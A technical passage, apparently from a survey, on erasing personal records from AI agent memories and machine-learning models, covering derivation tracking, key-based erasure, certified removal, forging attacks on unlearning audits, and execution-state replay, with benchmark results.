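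The guarantee has two gaps besides the limits described earlier. First, it holds only if the software captures the whole context, and a tool that reads the memory files another way would leave no trace in the log. Second, the proof covers the content of existing memories, but a record can also influence the agent by stopping it from writing a new one. Suppose Dana says on day 22 that she dislikes long contracts. Her profile already contains "prefers short commitments", so the assistant adds nothing. Deleting the closure then removes the only note on the subject, although without the day-12 message the assistant would probably have written one on day 22.

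The closure also usually contains far more than the record influenced. Xu and colleagues caution in their survey that a link between two items marks a possible influence and does not establish causation.

### Erasing a closure by destroying one key

Ameur and colleagues built a storage scheme, Linera, that erases a closure without having to search for its members. It encrypts each item under its own key and computes the key of a derived memory from the keys of its parents:

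$$k_o = H(k_{p_1}, \ldots, k_{p_m}, r_o).$$

*H* is a function that nobody can run backwards, *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the parents, and *r*ₒ is a secret value for the item. A message has no parents, so its key is its secret value. To read Dana's profile note, the software needs the key of the summary, and to get that key it needs the key of the day-12 message.

All the secret values come from one master key. To forget a message, the software replaces the master key with a version that can compute every secret value except that message's. The system can then no longer compute the summary's key or the note's from anything it holds. Old copies in backups also become unreadable, and the software does not have to know where they are. Every derived memory also has its own secret value, so a user can erase a wrong summary and keep the messages it was based on.

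Ameur and colleagues tested Linera on the 71 planted secrets mentioned earlier. The secrets were in ten long conversations totaling 5,953 turns, and a 7-billion-parameter model had written the memory for these conversations. An attacker with every file and the current keys looked for the exact secret, its topic in derived memories, and its embedding. The attacker learned something about 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 with separate, unrelated keys, and none with Linera.

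This experiment measures what a thief can read, so by itself it is evidence only about the retrieval standard. The claim about influence relies on the proof. If no memory outside the closure depends on the record, and the agent can no longer decrypt any memory inside the closure, the stored memories cannot carry the record's content into a later context.

### What the guarantee costs

The sound rule erases every memory that the model wrote while the forgotten message was in its context, even if the message did not affect the memory. In a run with a smaller model, forgetting one turn erased 58 derived memories on average.

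A simple formula predicts the loss. Let *f* be the number of original turns behind a memory, counting those that reached it through earlier summaries. If users forget a random fraction *p* of all turns, the memory survives only if all *f* of its turns do. The probability of losing it is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^f.$$

If a memory has a 1% chance of disappearing on each turn (*p* = 1%), the chance that it has disappeared is 4% after four turns, 50% after 69, and 87% after 200.

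An agent quickly reaches such numbers if it summarises whole sessions and reads its older summaries as it writes each new one. Ameur and colleagues compared this agent with one that extracts facts from four turns at a time and never reads its earlier memories. The answer scores below measure word overlap with the correct answers.

| | Session summaries | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
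| Derived memories lost after forgetting 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Derived memories lost after forgetting 10% of turns | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

Putting the average of 181.5 into the formula gives 84%, which is too high. Memories differ widely in how many turns they depend on, and those that depend on few turns survive much more often than the average suggests. When Ameur and colleagues applied the formula to each memory separately, it predicted 77.2%, close to the measured 73.0%.

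The last row shows that much of the damage can be repaired. After the erasure, the same model rewrote the lost memories from the remaining turns and memories. This required redoing 169 sessions for session summaries, which took 19 minutes, and making 57 short calls for four-turn windows.

Small windows look better on every line of the table, but they made the model copy secrets more faithfully, so an operator who uses them without tracking derivation leaks more. A model that sees only four turns also cannot connect a new message with something from last month, which is one reason people want an assistant with a memory. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, compromises by letting the model see at most five older messages, chosen for their relevance to the current question.

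Existing products were not designed with this loss in mind. The memory layer mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts. When Ameur and colleagues attached Linera to it and forgot two of six messages, only one of 11 memories survived. In a run with 60 messages, three of 130 memories survived.

### Guessing the parents

An operator can keep more memories when forgetting a turn by recording fewer parents for each memory. Ameur and colleagues tried a rule that lists only the three items in the context whose embeddings are closest to the new memory. Forgetting one turn then erased 2.5 derived memories on average, compared with 58 under the sound rule. But with the larger model and session summaries, the attacker still found the topic of 13 of the 71 secrets. The model had included the secret in a summary that was mostly about other things, and the rule had not listed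 the secret's turn as a parent. The attacker found none with four-turn windows. Ameur and colleagues advise against relying on such a rule to claim that derived data has been erased.

The rule is particularly unsuited to the influence standard because it relies on similar wording, and a record can still influence the agent when no similar wording remains. The note "Prefers short commitments" shares little wording with a message about quitting a job in March. If the context on day 15 also contained a complaint about a gym contract and two questions about subscriptions, the rule would probably list those three as the note's parents, and the note would remain after the message about the job was erased.

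Searching by similarity at the time of the request has the same weakness. Ohrimenko compared DeLLM, which follows the recorded contexts, with a system that deletes every message whose embedding is close enough to the request. To remove as much as DeLLM did, the similarity system had to loosen its threshold so far that its accuracy on facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 25.8%.

Another option is to ask the model which records it used. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on items that a model derives from a person's calendar, emails and other records, such as a list of "important contacts", which the person defines as people with at least a certain number of recent one-off meetings. When the software tracked only the records the model had cited, it detected every change in the definition but missed records that became relevant later. For example, if the list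 cites meetings with Ana, Ben and Chloé, several new meetings with someone else don't change any cited record, so the software misses them. Tracking whole sources, such as the entire calendar, marked more than 99% of the unchanged items as out of date.

Citations are an unreliable way to confirm an erasure because a model can read and use a record without citing it. For example, if a model leaves a restaurant off a list because of a remark about an allergy, nothing in the list calls for a citation to that remark.

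### Deciding what happens to the derived memories

Even with a complete record of parents, designs handle the items in the closure differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, count the records that support each shared item and remove the item only when the count reaches zero. This makes sense for an entry such as a company name that ten messages mention, but it is risky for a summary, because its text mixes information from its sources. Dana's night-time summary also mentions her dentist's appointment, so another message still supports the summary, and keeping it would also keep her plan.

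*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the text of everything. It follows a tradition going back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when a reason failed. When a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, PACMI marks the old address as superseded and the restaurant tips that depended on it as doubtful. Marked items rank lower in later searches but are not excluded, so the assistant can still answer a question about where the user used to live. This suits outdated facts but does not satisfy the influence standard, because a marked record can still enter the context and affect a reply.

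*MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws the whole closure from use at once, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining records and checks each item before returning it to service. It separates links that mean "this item helped to produce that one" from links that mean "these items are about similar things", and uses only the first kind to decide what to withdraw. In six existing memory systems, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed available after a record was deleted, corrected or replaced, compared with none in MemoRepair. That result follows from the design as long as the record of parents is complete. The experiments supplied a complete record, as did those of Saleh and colleagues and of PACMI, so none of them shows how well a working product would record parents on its own.

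Rebuilding after a deletion recovers only some derived items. Zhao and colleagues' system rebuilt and returned to service 22.4% of the items it had not marked for outright removal on a tool-use benchmark, and 5.1% on a benchmark of long-running tasks. It did not try to rebuild every item, because some could not be rebuilt without the deleted record and others were not worth the effort. A rebuilt item can also be wrong. In *MemShift*, four open-weight models had to recalculate values after a change, using the person's own definitions, and none got more than 25% of the changed values right. Ordinary code that applied the same definitions to the same records got at least 91%, and a Claude model that could see every relevant record came close to that. An operator who plans to erase closures and rebuild them therefore needs either a strong model or, for anything that follows a fixed rule, a program.

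## Exact and certified removal: what "never trained on it" means

Under the never-exposed standard, an operator who deletes a closure and rebuilds part of it needs to compare the result with the never-exposed twin. Researchers who remove data from trained models have used the same kind of comparison since 2015. Their definitions are precise enough that someone can prove a method satisfies them or calculate how far it falls short.

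### Retraining as the reference

Cao and Yang (2015) named the field in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. A member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show "Jeopardy!". The lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he deleted the search from his history. Cao and Yang proposed that a system should remove both the data to be forgotten and everything computed from it, so that it then runs as if the data had never existed.

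The obvious method is to delete the data and train the model again on the rest. This can be slow, and one detector of malicious code took over a day to retrain to forget a single sample. Cao and Yang found a shortcut for models that depend on their training data only through a few sums. A simple spam filter, for example, may need only the number of spam and ordinary messages that contain each word. To remove a message, the software subtracts it from those counts and recalculates the filter. This way, the malicious-code detector forgot a sample in less than a second.

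Most training also involves chance. The software picks random starting weights and presents the data in random order, so training twice on the same data gives two different models, and there is no single retrained model to match. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, therefore compare probability distributions. Let *A* be the training method, *D* the dataset, and *D*₋ᵢ the dataset without item *i*. A removal procedure *R* is exact if

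$$R(D, A(D), i) \overset{d}{=} A(D_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } D \text{ and } i.$$

Under exact unlearning, if retraining without the deleted data would produce a certain model 2% of the time, the removal procedure must also produce it 2% of the time. Ginart and colleagues count any extra data stored alongside the model as part of it, so the requirement also covers intermediate results saved from the original training.

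Retraining always satisfies this definition, so the research problem is to get the same result with less computation. This is easy for some models. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and labels a new case by looking up the most similar ones, so deleting an example from the list is exact unlearning. A memory store of raw messages works the same way until the agent writes a summary of them.

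### Training on separate shards

Removing an item's effect is harder in neural networks because each update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced, so the effect spreads to every later update. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) limits this spread by dividing the data before training begins.

1. The operator splits the data into shards, with each item in only one shard, and trains a separate model on each.
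2. Within a shard, the software adds the data one slice at a time and saves the weights before each new slice.
3. To answer a question, the models vote.
4. To remove an item, the software returns to the weights saved before that item's slice and retrains that one model from there, without the item.

The other models never saw the item, so they can stay as they are. The result is exact relative to retraining by the same sharded method. It does not match a single model trained on all the data at once, which might have been more accurate.

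With 20 shards, removing one item means retraining on at most 5% of the data, but the saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Eight requests for random items affect 6.7 of the 20 shards on average, and 60 requests affect about 19. In a test with 20 shards of 50 slices each, on a dataset of purchases, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight removals 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, 39 removals were only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, with each model trained on only a twentieth of the images. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

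### The certified-removal inequality

Exact unlearning allows no difference at all from retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a limited one. A removal mechanism *M* provides ε-certified removal for a training method *A* if

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in T\big)}{P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in T\big)} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}$$

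for every dataset *D*, every item *x* in it, and every set *T* of possible models.

- *A*(*D* \ *x*) is a model trained without *x*. It is the reference, and its probability is in the denominator.
- *M*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) is the model that results when someone trains on all the data and then applies the removal mechanism, which may use the dataset and the item itself.
- *T* can be any property of a model, such as "the third weight is positive". Since the inequality must hold for every *T*, an auditor gains nothing by finding a cleverer property to test.
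- ε sets how far the two probabilities may differ. At ε = 0 they are equal, and removal is exact. At ε = 0.1, if 10% of retrained models have some property, then between about 9% and 11% of the models after removal must have it.

The inequality fails completely if even one very rare model can come from removal but never from retraining. A second version therefore adds a small allowance δ:

$$P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in T\big) \le e^{\varepsilon} P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in T\big) + \delta,$$

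and the same with the two probabilities swapped. Roughly, δ is the probability that the ε bound does not hold.

Requiring the weights after removal to be close to the weights after retraining can fail to hide that an item was in the data, as an example from Guo and colleagues shows. Suppose a linear model has one weight for each training item, and that a weight is zero unless its item was in the data. A removal method that shrinks a weight to 0.001 leaves a model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't zero knows that the item was there.

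Their own mechanism works for linear models. It makes one correction to the weights, which moves them almost to where retraining would have put them. The small remaining error could still reveal something about the item, so the training method adds random noise to the objective from the start to hide the error. Each removal uses up some of the protection that the noise provides, until none is left and the operator has to retrain. When the task was recognising scenes in photographs, a removal took 0.48 seconds and retraining took 124 seconds. Supporting more than 10,000 removals before retraining reduced the model's accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

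Guo and colleagues ranked images of handwritten digits by how much each had affected the model, and the oddly shaped ones ranked highest. Removing them required the largest corrections. This matters for personal data because the records people most want erased are often unusual.

### What ε allows an auditor to conclude

Suppose an auditor receives a model and has to decide whether it had *x* removed or never trained on *x*, and considers both equally likely at the start. After examining the model, the auditor can update those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is at most e^ε. The odds in favour of the right answer are then at most e^ε to 1, so the auditor is right with probability at most

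$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

| ε | e^ε | Auditor's best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |

At ε = 0.1, the auditor can do hardly better than tossing a coin when telling the model from one that never saw the data. At ε = 3, the auditor could be right 19 times out of 20, so the certificate is weak support for claiming that nobody can tell the two apart. These figures are upper limits, and a real auditor may do much worse. Guo and colleagues ran their scene experiment at ε = 1.

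Under the second version of the definition, the limit becomes (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the value in the scene experiment, it is still 73.1%. The auditor's prior suspicion makes more difference than δ. An auditor who was 90% sure that the operator had removed *x* starts with odds of 9 to 1, and at ε = 1 can reach odds of about 24 to 1, or 96%.

Certified removal also limits what an auditor can learn about the content of the removed item. Suppose the item could have been *x* or *x*′, and the rest of the data is the same. After removal, the probability of any outcome in either case is within a factor of e^ε of its probability under the same retrained reference, so the probabilities in the two cases are within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other. At ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.22. A method that approximately satisfies the never-exposed standard therefore also approximately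 satisfies the influence standard, as long as both comparisons cover the same parts of the system.

### Outputs, weights and what other people saw

The definitions so far compare models, but a tester could instead compare only their answers. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) defines removal as exact if, for each possible input, the output after removal has the same distribution as the output after retraining.

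This is weaker than it looks because it considers one input at a time. Suppose retrained models get each of two questions right half the time, independently, while models after removal get both right half the time and both wrong the other half. The two groups look the same to anyone who asks only one of the questions, but asking both questions of several models from each group would soon reveal the difference.

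Two models can give identical outputs and still differ internally. For example, doubling all the values that reach a network's last layer and halving that layer's weights leaves the outputs unchanged. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that perfect agreement in outputs does not guarantee agreement in internal representations. They also looked for internal differences in small image classifiers that had supposedly forgotten one class of images, using a similarity score that runs up to 1 and ignores harmless changes such as uniform doubling. On images from the forgotten class, models that had never seen that class scored 0.80 on average against one another, and the original model, trained on everything, scored 0.58 against them. One removal method, SCRUB, reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept it at 99% on the others, but the resulting model scored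 only 0.52, so by this measure it resembled a retrained model less than the original did.

A low score does not prove that the model kept information, since removal may simply have disrupted the model. But Yong and colleagues report that models with such differences recovered the forgotten class faster when trained on a few of its images. An auditor who saw only the outputs could not have predicted this.

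Matching the weights settles the matter for the model, because everything the model computes comes from its weights. But it covers neither the rest of the operator's system nor the people who have already used it. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, include both. In their real run, a user sends data to a company and later asks the company to delete it. In their ideal run, the same user stays silent. Everyone else can exchange messages with the company in both. The company satisfies the definition if

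$$(\text{state}, \text{view})_{\text{real}} \;\approx\; (\text{state}, \text{view})_{\text{ideal}},$$

where the state is everything in the company's memory at the end, and the view is everything that other people saw during the run. The sign means that no test separates the two pairs with more than a negligible advantage. This is *deletion-as-confidentiality*, the stricter definition that Cohen, Smith and colleagues contrast with their own deletion-as-control.

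Comparing the whole state catches traces that comparing only the models would miss. For example, if a server stores files side by side and erases one, the gap may reveal the file's size.

Including the view rules out a public bulletin board. Suppose Alice posts that she is selling a blue bicycle, Bob reads the post, and Alice deletes it. Bob's view contains the bicycle in the real run but not in the ideal run, where Alice never posted. A test that checks whether Bob saw the bicycle always tells the two runs apart, and nothing the board does after Alice's request can change what Bob has read. The board can't know in advance which posts will be deleted, so it could satisfy the definition only by showing no posts to anyone. The definition suits private file storage, where only the owner sees a file.

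Garg and colleagues offer a weaker version for companies that share data with partners. A small storage company that rents space from a larger one can satisfy it by forwarding each deletion request, if the larger company also deletes properly. Another variant replaces the silent user in the ideal run with one who sends the same kinds of messages with different contents. The company may then remember that it deleted something but not what, which is close to the influence standard.

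Garg and colleagues' definition applies only if the person who requests deletion has passed nothing on to the rest of the world, because a company cannot track information that comes back to it that way. Dana passed something on when she signed the lease, so the definition does not cover the landlord's email.

### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, object that comparing weights cannot establish removal, because training on different data can produce the same weights. Each training update depends only on an average over a small batch of data. Suppose the two items in a batch contribute the values 2 and 4, and a user wants the second item removed. If two other items in the dataset have the values 1 and 5, they would have produced the same update, since both pairs average 3.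 The weights are then consistent with training that never used the user's item, even though the actual training did.

Suppose a regulator asks for a training log that lists the batches and the weights after each step, and recomputes the steps to check it. A dishonest operator can replace every batch that contains the user's item with one that gives almost the same update. The recomputation will match the log, so the operator can claim to have removed the item without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for a procedure, and that an operator can support only the claim that it ran a particular procedure which outsiders can audit.

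The objection defeats any attempt to certify removal by inspecting one set of weights. It is much weaker against the definitions above, which already describe procedures. Bourtoule and colleagues had noted that models trained on different data can have the same weights, and they chose to compare distributions partly for that reason. Under Guo and colleagues' inequality, an operator who does nothing passes only if the training method would have produced nearly the same distribution of models without the item. One coincidence between two batches does not establish that. Thudi and colleagues compare their own conclusion to differential privacy, which is also a property of a procedure.

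Later research questions how practical forging is. The regulator's recomputation never matches a log exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forging methods often left errors several orders of magnitude larger than these rounding differences, so a regulator could detect the forgery. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that the amount of data that could serve as a forgery within a tolerance *t* is limited to *t* to the power (*d* − *r*)/2, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the data and *r* is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the data hardly changes the update. If *t* is 0.01 and *d* − *r* is 20, the limit is 10⁻²⁰. A random batch would then almost never work, but a forger would search for a suitable one.

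Operators can also prove cryptographically that they ran the agreed procedure, without revealing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes such a system, with countermeasures against two published forging attacks. But no proof about training can show that the operator has no other copy of the data. Garg and colleagues consider this impossible to prove in general, and their definition only helps an honest company check whether its own system deletes properly.

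### What a retrained model still knows

A model that never trained on an item may still answer questions about it correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by removing two circles and a star from a dataset of shapes. A model retrained on the remaining data still recognises the removed circles, because many other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars do. Exact unlearning has to reproduce both results, so a method that made the model fail on the circles would have gone too far.

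The amount to remove is the difference that the item itself made. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with an existing memorisation score, which for an item with input *x*ᵢ and correct answer *y*ᵢ is

$$\Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus x_i)}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

If models trained with an ordinary picture of a cat label it correctly 98% of the time, and models trained without it do so 95% of the time, removing the picture should lower accuracy on it by three percentage points. If someone had mislabelled the picture as a chair, a model trained on it might reproduce that label 90% of the time, while one trained without it almost never would. Removal should then lower the rate from 90% to almost zero.

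Triantafillou and colleagues call this task *untraining*. They reserve *unlearning* for a larger task, in which the examples to be removed only illustrate a concept or behaviour, and the result is compared with a model trained without any example of it. The distinction corresponds to the one between erasing a record and erasing a fact. Unlearning is difficult in the same way as erasing a fact, because in practice nobody may be able to list every example of a behaviour.

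Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make almost the same distinction but reverse the terms. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified set of data, with retraining as the reference, and to use words such as suppression, editing or refusal for everything else. Readers who see that a model has "unlearned" something should therefore look for the reference model before drawing conclusions.

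Comparison with retraining can also require a model to lose skills it learned from the removed data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and now has to remove them. The model could refuse every problem in that collection and still keep the mathematical skill it gained from the solutions. Exact unlearning requires that skill to disappear if a model retrained without the solutions would lack it, but the skill may stay if the retrained model would have learned it from other data. A test that uses only the original problems cannot distinguish these cases.

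### Comparing a model before and after a deletion

The definitions of exact and certified removal concern the model after deletion. But other people may have seen the earlier model, and comparing the two can reveal what the operator deleted.

Suppose four people save 40, 50, 60 and 70 a month, and a service publishes the total, 220. Alice, who saved 50, asks for deletion, and the service publishes a new total of 170. It would have published the same total if Alice had never taken part, so the removal is exact, with ε = 0. But anyone who saw both totals can subtract them and learn that Alice saved 50.

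Alice might accept this risk to have her data removed. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about people who didn't request deletion. Suppose a service publishes the median of five people's values, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and uses the lower of the two middle values when the number of values is even. The median is 30 until Alice, whose value is 40, asks for deletion. That leaves 10, 20, 30 and 50, so the service now publishes a median of 20, which is another person's value.

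An exact median discloses somebody's value even when nobody deletes anything. To address this, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues give tasks that are safe until deletions begin. In one, a service publishes the approximate number of different numbers whose count in a dataset leaves a remainder of two when divided by three (2, 5, 8, 11 and so on). An attacker wants to learn which numbers the other participants contributed. Each of them contributed a different number, and the attacker owns many copies of every possible number, in multiples of three.

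The attacker selects some numbers and deletes two copies of each. The attacker's remaining copies of a selected number then leave a remainder of one when divided by three, so the total leaves a remainder of two only if another participant contributed that number too. The published count therefore shows how many of the selected numbers appear in the other participants' data. Deleting a third copy of each resets the remainders, and the attacker can repeat the process with a different selection. With enough counts, even slightly inaccurate ones, the attacker can reconstruct almost all of the data. For a modified task, the attacker needs to control only a small number of records, and that number can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows.

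This attack can work even when the service retrains perfectly, so deletion-as-control, which perfect retraining satisfies, permits it. Deletion-as-confidentiality rules the attack out, but it also forbids publishing an exact sum, because Alice's contribution changes what other people see. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues therefore propose that an attacker who sees the first result and then requests deletions should learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what follows from that result and the deleted values. An exact sum meets this requirement because the new sum follows from the old one and Alice's value, but a median does not. The requirement protects only the people who remain, and a service that ignored every deletion request would satisfy it, so it has to be used alongside a definition of removal.

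An agent that rebuilds its summaries after an erasure can leak in both ways. Suppose a team's assistant keeps a shared list of the three most serious complaints it has heard. After it erases one, a colleague who remembers the old list can see which complaint is missing. The colleague can also see the complaint that replaced it, which came from someone who had not asked for any erasure.

### How close large language models come

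Large language models rarely satisfy these definitions. Yoon and colleagues call exact unlearning a very strong requirement that large models seldom attain. Retraining would achieve it but would take a great deal of computation. Sharding reduces the computation, but each model then learns from a fraction of the data, and the ImageNet result suggests how much this can reduce accuracy on a hard task. Guo and colleagues' certificate requires a training objective with a single lowest point, which deep networks do not have.

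A certificate can cover a small component on top of a language model. Guo and colleagues processed film reviews with a language model trained on public text, and trained only a linear classifier on the reviews. Removing a review took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for retraining the classifier. The guarantee assumes that nobody will ask to remove anything from the public text.

When the data used to train the layers below the classifier is also private, the developer can train those layers with differential privacy. In a test on photographs of house numbers, that combination reached 71.2% accuracy at ε of about 0.1, while a network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7%. These were small image models, so the result is weak evidence of how much accuracy a large language model would lose under the same protection.

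Most methods for removing content from large language models come with no comparable guarantee. Some train the model to give certain answers less often or to refuse, some overwrite a fact with a different one, and others filter what users see. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which rewording a question, training the model a little further, or storing its weights at lower precision brought back supposedly forgotten content.

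Benchmarks often don't show the difference. TOFU, which uses invented authors, compares the model after removal with one retrained without the target data, but several later studies that used TOFU left out the retrained model and counted wrong answers as success. WMDP measures how far accuracy falls on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and has no retrained model to compare against. On such a test, a model that refuses every question can outscore a retrained one, which would try to answer and sometimes be partly right.

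For most agents, this gap affects only what the model learned before anyone used it. Dana's assistant and its twin can run on the same model, so we only need to compare their memory stores and other saved state, unless the provider has trained a later model on the deleted message.

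## Giving a running agent the state it would have had

A provider can't retrain a large language model for every deletion request, but it can often re-run an agent. The agent's weights stay fixed while people use it, and everything it knows about Dana came from a sequence of inputs that the software can log. Yao and colleagues use this to apply exact unlearning to agents. Their version, *execution-state unlearning*, requires that after a request to forget, the agent be in the state it would have been in if the record had never arrived.

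### The twin's history

Yao and colleagues describe an agent's history as a series of steps:

$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t; \theta).$$

*R*ₜ is the agent's state after step *t*, including its cache, its working memory and any tool calls it has planned but not yet made. *o*ₜ is the new input, such as a message from the user, a stored memory or the result of a tool call. θ is the model's weights, and *F* is everything the model and its software do with the input. If *F* involves no randomness, the starting state and the inputs determine the whole history.

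Suppose a record *z* arrives at step τ, and the agent is now at step *T*. Let *R*ₜ⁻ᶻ be the state after step *t* of the never-exposed twin, which receives the same inputs without *z*. An erasure procedure *U* is exact if

$$U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}.$$

When the model's output is partly random, the agent's behaviour after erasure only has to follow nearly the same probability distribution as the twin's. The distance between the two distributions, on a chosen measure, can be at most ε. In certified removal, ε instead limits a ratio of probabilities.

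### Replaying Dana's month

Each of Dana's thirty days counts as one step, so *T* = 30 and τ = 12. Her deletion on day 30 is a command to the software, not an input to the agent, so the twin does not receive it.

The real assistant and its twin start in the same state and receive the same inputs up to day 11, so *F* takes them through the same states. If the software saved the real assistant's state at the end of day 11, that saved state is also the twin's.

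From day 12 the two histories can differ everywhere. Each new state depends on the whole of the previous one, so unless someone can show which parts the model used, nobody can certify that anything written on or after day 12 is free of the message's influence. Yao and colleagues therefore recompute all the later states:

1. Find the step at which the record first arrived.
2. Restore a saved state from before that step.
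3. Feed in the later inputs in their original order, without the record, and let the agent write its summaries, notes and plans again.

The replayed assistant ends in the same state as the twin. It starts from the restored state, which is the twin's state on day 11. If the two match at the end of one day and receive the same input the next day, *F* gives both the same new state, so they match on every day up to day 30.

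The replay takes *T* − τ + 1 = 30 − 12 + 1 = 19 steps, compared with 30 for starting again from day 1. In the worst case, no exact method that can only read saved states and run *F* takes fewer steps, because the last saved state certain to belong to the twin's history is from day 11, and each run of *F* advances that history by one day.

Replay also restores things that deleting a closure would lose. The new summary for day 12 still mentions the dentist's appointment but not Dana's plan. When Dana says on day 22 that she dislikes long contracts, the assistant no longer has an old note on the subject, so it can write a new one. Ohrimenko's DeLLM deletes messages without generating replacements, so its history has gaps where the twin would have replies.

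The operator must have kept either a state from before day 12 and every input after it, or every input since the beginning. The old log and saved states still contain the message until the operator erases them too.

### How replay compares with other ways of forgetting

Yao and colleagues adapted 280 test sessions from three existing benchmarks. In each session, the agent received a target, such as a home address or an identifier returned by a tool, and used it in at least one answer. Depending on the benchmark, it also wrote the target into a summary or a plan. The researchers then applied each forgetting method to a copy of the same state and compared the result with an agent that had gone through the session without the target. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B.

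A separate test used 30 sessions in which a user ruled out one of two nearly equivalent providers and then withdrew that preference. The agent had to choose between the providers twice, with a different one listed first each time.

| Method | Sessions in which the target appeared | Distance from the twin's actions | Choices that avoided the excluded provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 0.37 | 100% |
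| Delete the stored record | 86–100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 0.39 | 100% |
| Remove the source text, keep what the agent derived from it | 39–94% | 0.33 | 80% |
| Remove the target's wording everywhere and rebuild | 0% | 0.39 | 100% |
| Remove the source and everything derived from it | 0% | 0.22 | Not tested |
| Replay | 0% | 0 | 32% |
| Never exposed | 0% | 0 | 32% |

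The first column of results counts sessions in which the target appeared in an answer, a tool call or a saved memory. Its ranges cover the three benchmarks. The distance is zero if the agent calls the same tools as the twin with the same arguments.

Deleting the stored record changed nothing, because the target was still in the running session's summaries, plans and cache. This result does not show what would happen in a new session that could read only the memory store.

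Telling the agent to forget seemed to work on one benchmark only because the test questions never required the target. Yao and colleagues then tried six kinds of question on 30 sessions from each benchmark, including a request to list what the agent knew and the question "what were you told to forget?". In every session, the agent revealed the target in response to at least one of the six.

The preference test detects influence that a search for the target's wording would miss. After the researchers removed the source text, the agent avoided the excluded provider in 80% of choices without ever stating the reason. An agent never exposed to the preference also avoided that provider 32% of the time, so the remaining 48 percentage points are the effect of text the first agent had derived from the preference.

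Removing the target's wording from the whole transcript did no better than doing nothing, because the agent had paraphrased the preference in its own summary. Adding the provider's name to the list of words to remove lowered the rate to 35%, close to the twin's, but removing those words only from the source text left it at 80%. An operator would also have to know in advance which words to list.

Removing the source and everything derived from it stopped the target from appearing, but the agent still acted differently from its twin, because it lacked summaries and plans that the twin would have had. When only the target's own entries were cut from the cache, the target still appeared in 93% of sessions on one benchmark, because the model had computed the later entries while reading the target. The agent's actions were also further from the twin's than with no erasure at all.

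Replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, while a full reset recomputed 1,235, about nine times as many. Most of that saving is possible without tracing the target, because an ordinary cache that reuses the shared beginning of the session reduced a reset to 202 tokens. Replay saved the rest by not recomputing later turns unrelated to the target. These were half of the later turns in the test sessions, and the experiment told the software exactly which ones they were. If every later turn depends on the target, replay recomputes as many tokens as a reset with a cache.

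The match between replay and the never-exposed agent is weaker evidence than it looks, because both run the same model on the same inputs. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the proof already guarantees this match when no chance is involved. The experiment therefore tests the software and measures the resources it uses, but it can't establish that the never-exposed agent is the right one to compare with.

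### Pairs of agents in AfterDeleteBench

The paired memories that Saleh and colleagues built, described earlier, test whether an answer came from the deleted message. With the copy that had received the invented code, the model gave the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar names and wording. With the control copy, it never gave the code in either set, so it was not guessing.

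A search for the complete code can miss information that remains. In another test, each code had a region, a word and a number, which the memory kept as three separate items. The complete code appeared nowhere in what the model could read, but the rule for joining the parts was public. With one question, three models reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes, depending on the model and the set of cases. When the researchers left out the number, no model produced a complete code, so a test that counts only complete codes would score this as perfect forgetting. Yet each model still revealed the region and the word in at least 69 of 104 cases.

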